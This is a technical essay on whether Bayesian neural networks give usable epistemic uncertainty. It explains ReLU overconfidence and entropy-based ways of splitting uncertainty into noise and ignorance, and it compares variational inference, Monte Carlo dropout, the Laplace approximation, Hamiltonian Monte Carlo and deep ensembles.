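# Whether Bayesian deep learning delivers usable epistemic uncertainty

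## What Bayesian neural networks promise and how the promise is tested

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network whose weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. An ordinary network returns one prediction for each input. With a Bayesian network, one can draw many settings of the weights, run the input through each, and see how much the predictions differ. This spread serves as a measure of the uncertainty that the training data leave. Bayesian deep learning applies this idea to the large networks in everyday use. Its main attraction is safety, because a classifier that reads medical scans or helps steer a car will eventually receive an input unlike anything in its training data, and its operators would like a warning when that happens.

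Bayesian neural networks predate deep learning. David MacKay published a practical Bayesian treatment of neural networks in 1992, and Radford Neal extended it over the following years. Notably, in 1995 he used an algorithm from physics to draw samples of the weights. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of the field, calls the Bayesian treatment "the most principled framework" for quantifying uncertainty. It also reports that Bayesian networks have consistently done worse in benchmarks than a much cruder method, which trains several ordinary networks and averages their predictions.

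### One network and its confidence

A classification network takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and passes it through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions to produce a score for each class. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Practitioners call the largest probability the network's confidence. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) describes training as repeatedly adjusting the weights in the direction that lowers a loss, the average penalty on the training examples. Training ends with a single setting of the weights.

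Nothing in this procedure controls the confidence on inputs far from the training data, and for a common type of network that confidence is bound to be too high. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and the scores are a linear function of the input within each one. If we multiply an input by larger and larger factors, it eventually enters a region and stays there. The highest score's lead over the others then grows linearly with the factor, so the softmax probability of that class approaches 1. This happens in almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes share the same linear coefficients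 in a region.

Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but Hein and colleagues also found high confidence on unfamiliar images in their experiments. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and aeroplanes. Its average confidence was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten categories, and about 0.83 on smoothed random noise.

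Some non-Bayesian models avoid this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues also proved that the older radial basis function network gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from its data, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) showed that adding an extra class to an ordinary network in the right way rules out arbitrarily high confidence there. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current image models start out underconfident and stay much better calibrated than the 2018 models when the images change, although the change still tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy. Overconfidence still occurs, however. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested sixteen pretrained models for satellite images and reported an average accuracy of 0.15 under the heaviest simulated cloud, with confidence so high that a rule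 to abstain on low confidence accepted nearly every prediction.

### A distribution over networks

The Bayesian remedy begins with a prior $p(w)$, a probability distribution over the weights $w$ chosen before seeing any data. Most often it is a Gaussian centred on zero, independent for each weight. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the observed labels in the training data $D$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

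$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D \mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

The denominator $p(D)$ is the integral of the numerator over all possible weights, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. To predict the label $y$ of a new input $x$, one averages the predictions of all networks, each weighted by its posterior probability. This is the Bayesian model average:

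$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

Ordinary training with weight decay looks for the highest point of the posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, and ignores the rest of the distribution. This is because the negative logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant, the usual classification loss summed over the training examples plus a term from the prior. If the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, that term is proportional to the squared size of the weights, which is the weight decay penalty engineers add to discourage large weights.

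The weight settings that standard training discards could matter a great deal on unfamiliar inputs. Many different settings fit the training data about equally well. Their predictions have to agree near the data, since a network that predicts the training labels badly has a low likelihood and hardly counts in the average. Farther away, they can disagree. If they do, the average moves towards equal probabilities, and the disagreement itself is a warning. Much of the argument depends on whether they disagree there, which the prior has to determine because there are no data to settle it.

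The integral has no exact solution for a network with millions of weights, so every practical method approximates it, usually by averaging over a modest number of sampled networks. The main methods are mean-field variational inference, Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell proposed the deep ensemble, the cruder method mentioned above, in 2017 as an alternative to Bayesian networks. One trains several networks separately on the same data, each from its own random starting weights, and averages their predicted probabilities. Five networks is common, which takes five times the computation of one. Each member is roughly a MAP estimate, or at least a local peak of the posterior, and different starts tend to end at different peaks, so some researchers regard the ensemble as a rough Bayesian model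 average. However, Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, analysed a setting in which training fits the data exactly, and proved that the variance across the ensemble is then only leftover noise from the random starting weights, on a scale that the engineer sets. An ensemble may still be useful in that case, but its spread can't be assumed to match the posterior's.

### Noise and ignorance

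A model may predict 50/50 because the outcome is random or because the training data are not enough to determine the answer. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026) describes aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain for someone who knew the true probability of every label for the given input. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that this knowledge would remove.

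The usual way to separate them rests on entropy, a measure of how undecided a probability distribution is: $H[p] = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits and a fair coin 1 bit. Write $\bar p$ for the Bayesian model average at an input and $p_w$ for the prediction of a single network with weights $w$. Then

$$\underbrace{I(y; w)}_{\text{epistemic}} = \underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\, H[p_w]}_{\text{aleatoric}},$$

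where $\mathbb{E}_w$ is the average over the posterior. In words, take the entropy of the average prediction and subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions. The difference is the mutual information between label and weights: how much one would expect to learn about the weights from seeing the label.

Suppose there are two classes and two sets of sampled networks, each with an average prediction of 50/50. The total entropy is 1 bit for both sets. In the first set, every network outputs 0.5, so the average entropy of the individual networks is also 1 bit and the epistemic uncertainty is 0. In the second set, half of the networks output 0.99 and half output 0.01. Each of these networks has an entropy of only about 0.08 bits, so the epistemic uncertainty is about 0.92 bits. The two sets have the same averaged prediction but call for different responses. More labelled examples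 might well resolve the disagreement in the second set, whereas every network in the first set already gives the two classes equal probability.

For predictions of a quantity rather than a class, variance takes the place of entropy. If network $m$ of $M$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, then

$$\mathrm{Var}[y \mid x] = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

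The same sum works for the two-class example with the labels coded as 0 and 1. The total variance is 0.25 for both sets of networks. All of it is aleatoric in the set where every network outputs 0.5, and about 0.24 of it is epistemic in the set where the outputs split between 0.99 and 0.01.

Researchers disagree about what these formulas measure. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) points out that "epistemic" has been used for several different quantities, including the entropy of the weights, the mutual information above, and the amount by which predictive entropy would fall after unlimited further data. With finite data, the mutual information is only an estimate of this fall and can be inaccurate. Even the ranking of simple cases depends on the definition. Suppose half of the sampled networks output exactly 0 and half exactly 1. If epistemic uncertainty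 is measured by disagreement, using mutual information, it is at its maximum of 1 bit. If it is measured by how many models remain plausible, it is small, because only two are left. Under one proposed set of axioms, the maximum belongs instead to a uniform spread of outputs between 0 and 1. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) calculates that the mutual information of that spread is only about 0.28 bits.

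Young's objection goes deeper, because it shows a conflict between the standard measure and the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. In Young's example, every training input is $X=0$, and its label is a fair coin flip. At $X=1$ the label equals a fixed hidden bit, about which the training data contain no information. The mutual information at $X=1$ stays at 1 bit however many training examples one collects. By the measure, this uncertainty is therefore wholly epistemic, but by the definition it is not epistemic at all, although a single label observed at $X=1$ would remove it. The dispute can reasonably be settled by asking, as Alamri and colleagues do, which resource would reduce the uncertainty. More data of the same kind, data from elsewhere and a richer model remove different things. Mutual information still works well as a warning in Young's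 example, because it stays at its maximum at $X=1$, where the input is as unfamiliar as it can be.

### What would make the uncertainty usable

An uncertainty estimate may be needed for several purposes. One is to rank predictions by how likely they are to be wrong, so that a doctor can check the most doubtful tenth. Another is to flag unfamiliar inputs. These include out-of-distribution inputs, such as the house numbers above, which could hardly have come from the source of the training data, and the milder case of covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. A third is to supply probabilities that one can use without adjustment when weighing the possible outcomes of a decision. The amount of computation must also be manageable. Ensembles multiply the computation needed for training, and methods that sample networks at prediction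 time multiply the computation needed for each prediction.

Researchers use a handful of metrics for these jobs:

- Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the class with the highest probability is the correct one.
- Log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that in fact occurred, so that a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one.
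- Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after one has sorted the predictions into groups of similar confidence.
- AUROC is the probability that an uncertainty score ranks a random out-of-distribution input above a random ordinary one, with 0.5 as the level of chance.

Each of these measures can mislead. A model that outputs 0.1 for each of ten equally common classes, whatever the input, is perfectly calibrated but useless. Gillis and Trappenberg also warn that good calibration on familiar data is a weak guide to calibration under shift. AUROC hides the trade-off that an operator faces. When Hein and colleagues used the confidence of their CIFAR-10 network to pick out house numbers, the AUROC was 0.85, but a threshold that accepted 95% of the ordinary images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

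### From Bayes' rule to a warning

The case for trusting a Bayesian network's epistemic uncertainty rests on a chain of four claims.

1. The approximation that the computer produces is close to the true posterior.
2. The prior is sensible, meaning that it gives reasonable weight to the kinds of function that might be true.
3. The model class contains the truth: some setting of the weights reproduces the process that generated the labels.
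4. Disagreement among networks drawn from the posterior then tracks ignorance. It is high where the data leave the answer open and low where they settle it.

Bayes' rule guarantees none of them. It specifies how to update a prior, but, as Bickford Smith and colleagues stress, a prediction can be optimal under the rule without the underlying beliefs matching reality. If the prior favours functions that all flatten out in the same way beyond the data, functions drawn from the exact posterior will agree there, where a warning is most needed. If no network in the class is right, more data can make the posterior concentrate on the least bad one and the disagreement disappear. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls doubt about the adequacy of the model itself ontological uncertainty and separates it from epistemic uncertainty, which concerns quantities inside the model.

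Even if the rest of the chain holds, the claim that disagreement tracks ignorance needs separate evidence, because disagreement is computed from the model alone, without the true labels. One way to test whether it rises where predictions are poor is to compare it with regret, the excess expected error over the best possible prediction at a given input.

A poor benchmark result does not show which claim has failed. If Monte Carlo dropout fails to flag unfamiliar images, it may be approximating the posterior badly, in which case better sampling would help. But the posterior itself may be at fault, and then better sampling would reproduce the failure more accurately. A good result is ambiguous too, because a poor approximation can produce uncertainty that the exact posterior lacks. Telling these cases apart requires the exact posterior or something very close to it. This is possible for problems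 small enough to solve completely, and for a few real networks on which researchers have used enormous amounts of computing.

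## How the four main approximations to the posterior work

Computing the numerator of Bayes' rule for a single setting of the weights takes only one pass over the training data. The denominator $p(D)$ is much harder to compute because it is an integral over all settings. If each weight could take only ten values, a network with a million weights would have $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ settings. In linear regression with Gaussian noise, the integral has a closed-form solution, but the nonlinear functions between a network's layers prevent this. Sampling settings at random from the prior does not help either, because nearly all of them fit the data too badly to contribute much to the integral.

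Variational inference, Monte Carlo dropout and the Laplace approximation replace the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(w)$ that is easy to sample from. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo targets the true posterior and explores it step by step, using only the numerator of Bayes' rule.

### Variational inference

Variational inference turns the problem into one of optimisation. One chooses a family of simple distributions with adjustable parameters and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_q[\log q-\log p]$, which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The posterior's unknown denominator seems to block the calculation, but it separates out:

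$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D\mid w)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big).$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising the evidence lower bound (ELBO) lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The ELBO contains only the likelihood and the prior. Its first term rewards distributions whose networks fit the data, and its second penalises distributions that differ from the prior.

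The most common family is the mean-field Gaussian, which gives each weight its own mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ and treats the weights as independent. If the prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the penalty for one weight is

$$\log\frac{s}{\sigma_j} + \frac{\sigma_j^2+\mu_j^2}{2s^2} - \frac12 .$$

This is smallest at $\mu_j=0$ and $\sigma_j=s$, so a weight that the data barely constrain returns to the prior, while $\sigma_j$ shrinks for a weight that the fit depends on.

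Independence is a strong assumption that can make the approximation too narrow. Suppose the true posterior over two weights is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 for each and a correlation of 0.95, so the data determine the difference between the weights much better than their sum. The mean-field Gaussian with the highest ELBO has standard deviations of only $\sqrt{1-0.95^2}\approx 0.31$, because a wider one would often sample combinations of weights that are very improbable under the posterior.

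To climb the ELBO, one needs its gradient. The difficulty is that the expectation is over $q$, which itself changes as training adjusts it. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, solved this for network weights with the reparameterisation trick and called the resulting algorithm Bayes by Backprop. At each step it draws a standard Gaussian number $\epsilon_j$ for every weight and computes

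$$w_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\,\epsilon_j, \qquad \sigma_j = \log(1+e^{\rho_j}),$$

where the second formula keeps $\sigma_j$ positive whatever the value of $\rho_j$. All the randomness now comes from $\epsilon$, which has no adjustable parameters, so $w$ is an ordinary differentiable function of $\mu$ and $\rho$. Write $f=\log q(w)-\log p(w)-\log p(D\mid w)$ for the estimate of the negative ELBO from this one sample. The algorithm then moves $\mu$ and $\rho$ a small distance against the gradients

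$$\Delta_\mu = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial \mu}, \qquad \Delta_\rho = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\,\frac{\epsilon}{1+e^{-\rho}}+\frac{\partial f}{\partial \rho}.$$

The term $\partial f/\partial w$ is the gradient that ordinary training computes anyway, and it serves for both updates.

Blundell and colleagues also tried to learn the prior's parameters during training, which made the results worse. They explain that a prior has few parameters, so it quickly adapts to the poor initial weights and then penalizes moving the weights away from them. They settled on a fixed mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, gives default standard deviations of 1.5 and 0.1, respectively.

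Bayes by Backprop stores two numbers per weight, which doubles the parameters, and at prediction time it needs one pass through the network for every sampled set of weights. The sampling also makes the gradients noisy. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, traces part of this noise to the way samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian almost all lie in a thin shell far from the mean. With a million independent weights, each with a standard deviation of 1, nearly every sample is between 997 and 1,003 units from the mean. Farquhar proposes a modified distribution that places samples closer to the mean.

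A newer optimiser, Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), fits the same mean-field Gaussian in a different way. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, built it to resemble Adam, the standard optimiser for large networks. IVON samples the weights from the current Gaussian, computes the gradient $\hat g$ of the average loss on a small random batch of data, and estimates the curvature of the loss for each weight as

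$$\hat h_j = \hat g_j\,\frac{w_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j^2}.$$

If the loss curves upwards along a weight, its gradient tends to be higher when the sampled value lies above the mean and lower when it lies below. The product is then positive on average. IVON keeps a running average $h_j$ of these estimates, with an extra term in the update that prevents it from becoming negative. It divides each step of the mean by $h_j+\delta$, where $\delta$ is the weight decay, and sets

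$$\sigma_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda\,(h_j+\delta)}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ normally equals the number of training examples. With a million examples and $h_j+\delta=0.01$, the standard deviation is 0.01. Setting $\lambda$ higher than the number of examples makes the Gaussian narrower than the one that maximizes the ELBO, much like a cold posterior.

An earlier optimiser of this type had to square the gradient of each training example separately, which about doubled the computation. IVON needs only one extra multiplication per weight, and Shen and colleagues used it to train a 773-million-weight version of the language model GPT-2 from scratch in about the same time as Adam. For predictions, they either averaged 64 sampled networks or used a single network with each weight set to its mean, which takes less computation but can't show disagreement between networks.

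### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. During training it switches off a random selection of units, the elements that make up each layer, and makes a new selection for every example. Ordinarily one switches all units back on for prediction and scales the weights to compensate. Monte Carlo dropout leaves the random switching on. One runs the same input through the network $S$ times, obtains outputs $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_S$, and computes

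$$\mathbb{E}[y]\approx\frac1S\sum_{s}\hat y_s, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[y]\approx\frac1\tau+\frac1S\sum_s \hat y_s^2-\Big(\frac1S\sum_s\hat y_s\Big)^2 .$$

The sample variance of the outputs is the epistemic part. The constant $1/\tau$ is the aleatoric part and is the same for every input. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) derives $\tau=p\,\ell^2/(2n\delta)$, where $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit, $\ell$ a length-scale in the prior, $n$ the number of training examples and $\delta$ the weight decay. In classification, the prediction is the average of the class probabilities from each pass.

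Their claim is that a network trained with dropout has already undergone variational inference. The model behind the argument is a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and a deep one stacks several. Gal and Ghahramani approximate it by a network with random weight matrices, so the posterior is again a distribution over weights. For the approximating distribution they choose

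$$W_i = M_i\,\mathrm{diag}(z_i), \qquad z_{ij}=1 \text{ with probability } p_i \text{, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Under $q$, each layer's weights are a fixed matrix $M_i$ with random columns set to zero, which has the same effect as dropping the units that feed those columns.

The negative ELBO for this $q$ has two parts. The first is a sum over training examples, each contributing an expectation over the random matrices. A single draw, meaning one random selection of units per example, gives an unbiased estimate of each expectation, and with these estimates the sum becomes the usual dropout loss. The second part, the divergence from the prior, is approximately a multiple of the squared size of $M_i$, which is weight decay. Minimising the dropout loss with weight decay therefore approximately maximises an ELBO.

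The derivation shows that dropout training searches a family of distributions, but it does not guarantee that the best member is near the posterior. The width of $q$ is a particular concern because engineers usually set the dropout rate by hand. If the probability of keeping a unit is 0.9, a weight with trained value $M$ has a mean of $0.9M$ and a standard deviation of $0.3M$ under $q$. Its relative spread is one third whether the network has seen a hundred examples or a million, whereas a posterior normally narrows as data accumulate. Shen and colleagues accept that dropout has a variational interpretation but say that it avoids optimising the variational objective directly.

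The method is appealing because it adds no computation to the training of a network that already uses dropout, and the $S$ passes at prediction time can run in parallel.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation also starts from a network trained in the ordinary way. Training with weight decay finds the MAP estimate $w^*$, a peak of the posterior. Near a peak, the logarithm of a smooth density looks like an upside-down parabola:

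$$\log p(w\mid D)\approx \log p(w^*\mid D)-\tfrac12\,(w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss (data term plus weight decay) at $w^*$. Exponentiating both sides gives a Gaussian with mean $w^*$ and covariance $\Sigma=H^{-1}$. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss curves steeply and wide in directions where it is flat.

The exact Hessian is expensive to compute, and it may have negative curvature in some directions if training stopped short of a true peak, in which case no Gaussian exists. Nearly all implementations therefore use the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix,

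$$H\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i^\top\Lambda_i J_i+\frac{1}{s^2}I ,$$

where $J_i$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs at training input $x_i$ with respect to the weights, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the prior. $\Lambda_i$ measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves as the outputs change. For a two-class problem with predicted probability $\pi$ it equals $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 0.25 at $\pi=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $\pi=0.99$. Examples that the network already classifies with confidence thus barely narrow the Gaussian. The formula omits the second derivatives of the network itself, and it never produces negative curvature.

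Size is the remaining obstacle. ResNet-50, a common image network, has 25.6 million weights, so its matrix has about 650 trillion entries, and the time to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width. There are several ways to shrink it:

- The diagonal version keeps only the curvature of each weight by itself. Storage and inversion are then as cheap as storing the weights, but all correlations disappear. In the example of two weights with a correlation of 0.95, it gives the same standard deviation of 0.31 as mean-field variational inference.
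- The Kronecker-factored version, KFAC, ignores correlations between layers and writes the matrix for each layer as a product of two small ones, which describe its inputs and its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it stores two million numbers in place of a trillion.
- The last-layer version treats every earlier layer as fixed. If the final layer connects 512 features to ten classes, only 5,120 weights remain, and even their full covariance matrix, with 26 million entries, is manageable.

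*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) combines the last two as the default in its software library. This default leaves out uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute.

One could now sample weights from the Gaussian and run the network with each sample, but this often gives poor predictions. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, explain why. The Gauss–Newton matrix is the exact Hessian of a different model, in which the network's output is a linear function of the weights around $w^*$. They argue that one should make predictions with that model too:

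$$f_{\text{lin}}(x,w)=f(x,w^*)+J(x)(w-w^*), \qquad \mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top .$$

They illustrate this with a two-weight network fitted to data that step up from 0 to 1. The true posterior includes only rising curves, but the symmetric Gaussian also includes negative slopes. When a negative slope is sampled, the original network predicts a step down, whereas the linear model extends the network's behaviour near $w^*$ and predicts sensibly. In the last-layer version, the outputs are already linear in the uncertain weights, so linearising changes nothing.

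For a network with a single output, an equivalent form of the variance makes its source easier to see:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=k(x,x)-k_{xD}\,(K_{DD}+\Lambda^{-1})^{-1}\,k_{Dx}, \qquad k(x,x')=s^2\,J(x)J(x')^\top .$$

Here $K_{DD}$ contains $k$ for all pairs of training inputs, and $k_{xD}$ contains $k$ between $x$ and each training input. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is how much the data reduce it. An input keeps its full prior variance if its output depends only on combinations of weights that don't affect the output on any training example. The variance can therefore flag an unfamiliar input only if the trained network gives that input an unusual $J(x)$. If the network maps an unfamiliar image to the same internal features as a familiar one, the last-layer variance is the same for both.

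For regression, the predictive variance is $\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]$ plus the noise variance. For two classes, a standard formula gives the probability as the sigmoid (the two-class softmax) of $m/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}$, where $m$ and $v$ are the mean and variance of the score and $\pi$ is now the circle constant. A mean score of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 with zero variance, 0.81 with a variance of 16 and 0.65 with a variance of 100.

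After training, the last-layer version needs roughly one more pass over the data, and its predictions take hardly longer than those of the original network. Daxberger and colleagues found that deep ensembles, mean-field variational inference and a stochastic-gradient version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needed two to five times the computing time of ordinary training and prediction. However, the prior width $s$ usually needs tuning after training. Some engineers choose the value that gives the best predictions on held-out data, and others use the Laplace estimate of $p(D)$. Some tune it on examples of out-of-distribution inputs, and their success at flagging similar inputs is then due partly to the tuning and partly to Bayes' rule.

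### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes from physics, where four researchers introduced it in 1987 for simulations of the strong nuclear force. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, explains it with a frictionless puck that slides over a surface of varying height. The position of the puck is the current setting of the weights. The height of the surface, or potential energy, is

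$$U(w)=-\log\big[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big],$$

which is the ordinary training loss, summed over the data, plus weight decay. Settings with high posterior probability lie in valleys. The puck also has a momentum $r$, with one component per weight, and its total energy is $H(w,r)=U(w)+\tfrac12 r^\top r$, where $H$ now stands for energy and no longer for the Hessian.

Each round of the algorithm has three steps.

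1. Draw a new momentum $r$ from a standard Gaussian, as if someone gave the puck a random kick.
2. Simulate the motion for $L$ leapfrog steps of size $\eta$. One leapfrog step updates the momentum by half a step, the position by a full step, and the momentum by another half:
$$r\leftarrow r-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\nabla U(w), \qquad w\leftarrow w+\eta\, r, \qquad r\leftarrow r-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\nabla U(w).$$
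3. Accept the end point $(w',r')$ as the next sample with probability $\min\{1,\exp[H(w,r)-H(w',r')]\}$. Otherwise return to the starting point and count it again.

The unknown denominator $p(D)$ would only add a constant to $U$, and the constant cancels in the acceptance test. Real frictionless motion conserves total energy, so a perfect simulation would accept every proposal. The test corrects for errors from taking steps of finite size. The correction is exact because a leapfrog path run backwards returns to its start, and because the steps preserve volume in the space of positions and momenta. Without the random kicks, the total energy would stay nearly constant, and the puck could never climb higher than its initial energy allows.

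Neal works through an example with the same two-weight Gaussian as above, with a correlation of 0.95. In 25 steps of size 0.25, the puck travels from one end of the long, narrow valley to the other. A random walk would take far longer to cover that distance. The simulation error raises the total energy by 0.41, so the sampler accepts the move with probability $e^{-0.41}\approx0.66$. The simulation becomes unstable when the step size exceeds 0.45, which is twice the standard deviation across the valley (about 0.22), so the narrowest direction of a posterior limits the step size in every direction.

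HMC requires no assumptions about the posterior's shape. Its samples converge to the true posterior if it runs long enough, except in special cases where the motion repeats itself exactly. But convergence may take longer than is practical. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) calls HMC a local sampler, which explores a single valley efficiently but has difficulty crossing the ridges between valleys. Every leapfrog step also needs the gradient over the entire training set, so one proposal of 25 steps takes about as much computation as 25 passes of ordinary training, and the total on real networks has been enormous. Prediction then requires a pass through the network for every sample kept.

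### Sampling with small batches

Ordinary training avoids full passes by estimating the gradient on a small random batch $B$. A sampler can do the same by using

$$\nabla\tilde U(w)=-\frac{n}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\nabla\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)-\nabla\log p(w).$$

With 50,000 examples and batches of 100, each step costs one five-hundredth of a full gradient. Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed the simplest such sampler in 2011. Their stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Gillis and Trappenberg list as the first scalable method of this kind, takes ordinary training steps and adds noise:

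$$w\leftarrow w-\frac{\alpha}{2}\nabla\tilde U(w)+\sqrt{\alpha}\;\xi, \qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

The added noise has variance equal to the learning rate $\alpha$, the amount needed for the weights to move around the posterior instead of settling at a peak. Choosing batches at random adds more noise, with variance proportional to $\alpha^2$. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, this batch noise becomes negligible, but the sampler also moves more slowly. At any practical learning rate, the samples come from a somewhat distorted distribution.

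Using the minibatch gradient without other changes harms HMC more, because the errors accumulate in the momentum. *Stochastic Gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2014) compares them to a random wind that pushes a hockey puck ever farther across the ice. Its remedy is a friction term in the momentum update that removes energy at the rate the noise adds it. With very strong friction, the method becomes SGLD. The balance is exact only if the steps are infinitely small and the amount of minibatch noise is known, and in practice that amount has to be estimated. An acceptance test would correct the remaining error but would again require full passes over the data, so most users skip it.

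Researchers disagree about how much this bias matters. *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) argues for much wider use of sampling and treats the bias as a minor error. In their view, strict acceptance tests reject almost every proposal in large networks, and a poor starting point or too few samples usually does more harm than the size of the steps. They report that once each run has a good starting point, recent samplers take about as long as the initial training, whereas older ones took 10 or 100 times longer. By their count, however, predictions from a sampled network can still require up to 1,000 times as much computation as those from a single one. Their case is strongest for someone who wants good predictions, but an uncorrected error of unknown size is a more serious problem for someone who wants to know what the exact posterior predicts for an unfamiliar input.

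### Peaks and correlations

The methods differ most in whether they can cover several peaks of the posterior and whether they can represent correlated weights. The table includes deep ensembles for comparison.

| Method | Peaks it covers | Correlations between weights | Cost beyond ordinary training | Cost of a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field variational inference | One | None | Twice the parameters; little extra time with IVON | One pass per sample |
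| Monte Carlo dropout | One trained solution with random units off | Only among weights that share a unit | None if the network already uses dropout | One pass per sample |
| Laplace | One | All, within layers or none, depending on the version | About one pass over the data for the last layer | Close to one pass for the last layer |
| HMC | Any in principle, often one in practice | Any | Many full passes over the data per sample | One pass per sample |
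| Deep ensemble | Up to one per network | None around each peak, since it has no width there | One full training run per extra network | One pass per network |

Missing a peak is often harmless. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes. A layer of 100 units can be ordered in about $10^{158}$ ways, so every peak has a vast number of copies that would add nothing to the average prediction. Missing peaks matters when they correspond to different functions, since those functions could give different predictions for unfamiliar inputs. Daxberger and colleagues judge from experiments that using a single peak may limit predictions less than one would expect.

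Farquhar makes a similar case about correlations. A linear network with one hidden unit computes $a(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$. Even if $a$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are independent, the effective slopes $ab_1$ and $ab_2$ are generally correlated, because both contain $a$. Depth thus produces correlations between the quantities that determine predictions, even when the weights themselves are uncorrelated. Farquhar proves that a network with independent weights and three sufficiently wide layers can express essentially any distribution over predictions. This shows that a good mean-field approximation exists in such a network, but not that optimising the ELBO will find it, since the same family also contains bad approximations.

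### Whether a deep ensemble counts as Bayesian

The argument for calling deep ensembles Bayesian is that the Bayesian model average is an integral, and a good way to estimate it with only five or ten networks is to use ones that have high posterior density and compute different functions. Separate training runs produce such networks. Ten networks sampled from a narrow Gaussian around one peak may all compute nearly the same function and so give a worse estimate.

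Sommer and Rügamer object that ensembles are valid approximations to the posterior only in special cases. An ensemble weights its networks equally, whereas the posterior weights each peak by its total probability, which depends on width as well as height. Adding more networks does not correct this. It only gives a more precise estimate of where training tends to end up, which depends on the optimiser and the random starting weights. In linear regression with more examples than weights, for example, the loss normally has a single minimum. Every member of the ensemble reaches it, so they do not disagree, although the posterior still has some width.

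In the same linear model, the ensemble can be exactly right if there are more weights than examples and the labels contain no noise. Gradient descent then changes only the combinations of weights that the data determine and leaves the rest at their starting values. If the starting weights come from the prior and training uses no weight decay, the trained networks are exact samples from the posterior. This clarifies Young's result about noise left over from the starting weights. In this linear case, that noise is the correct epistemic uncertainty if its scale matches the prior, but engineers normally choose the scale to make training run smoothly.

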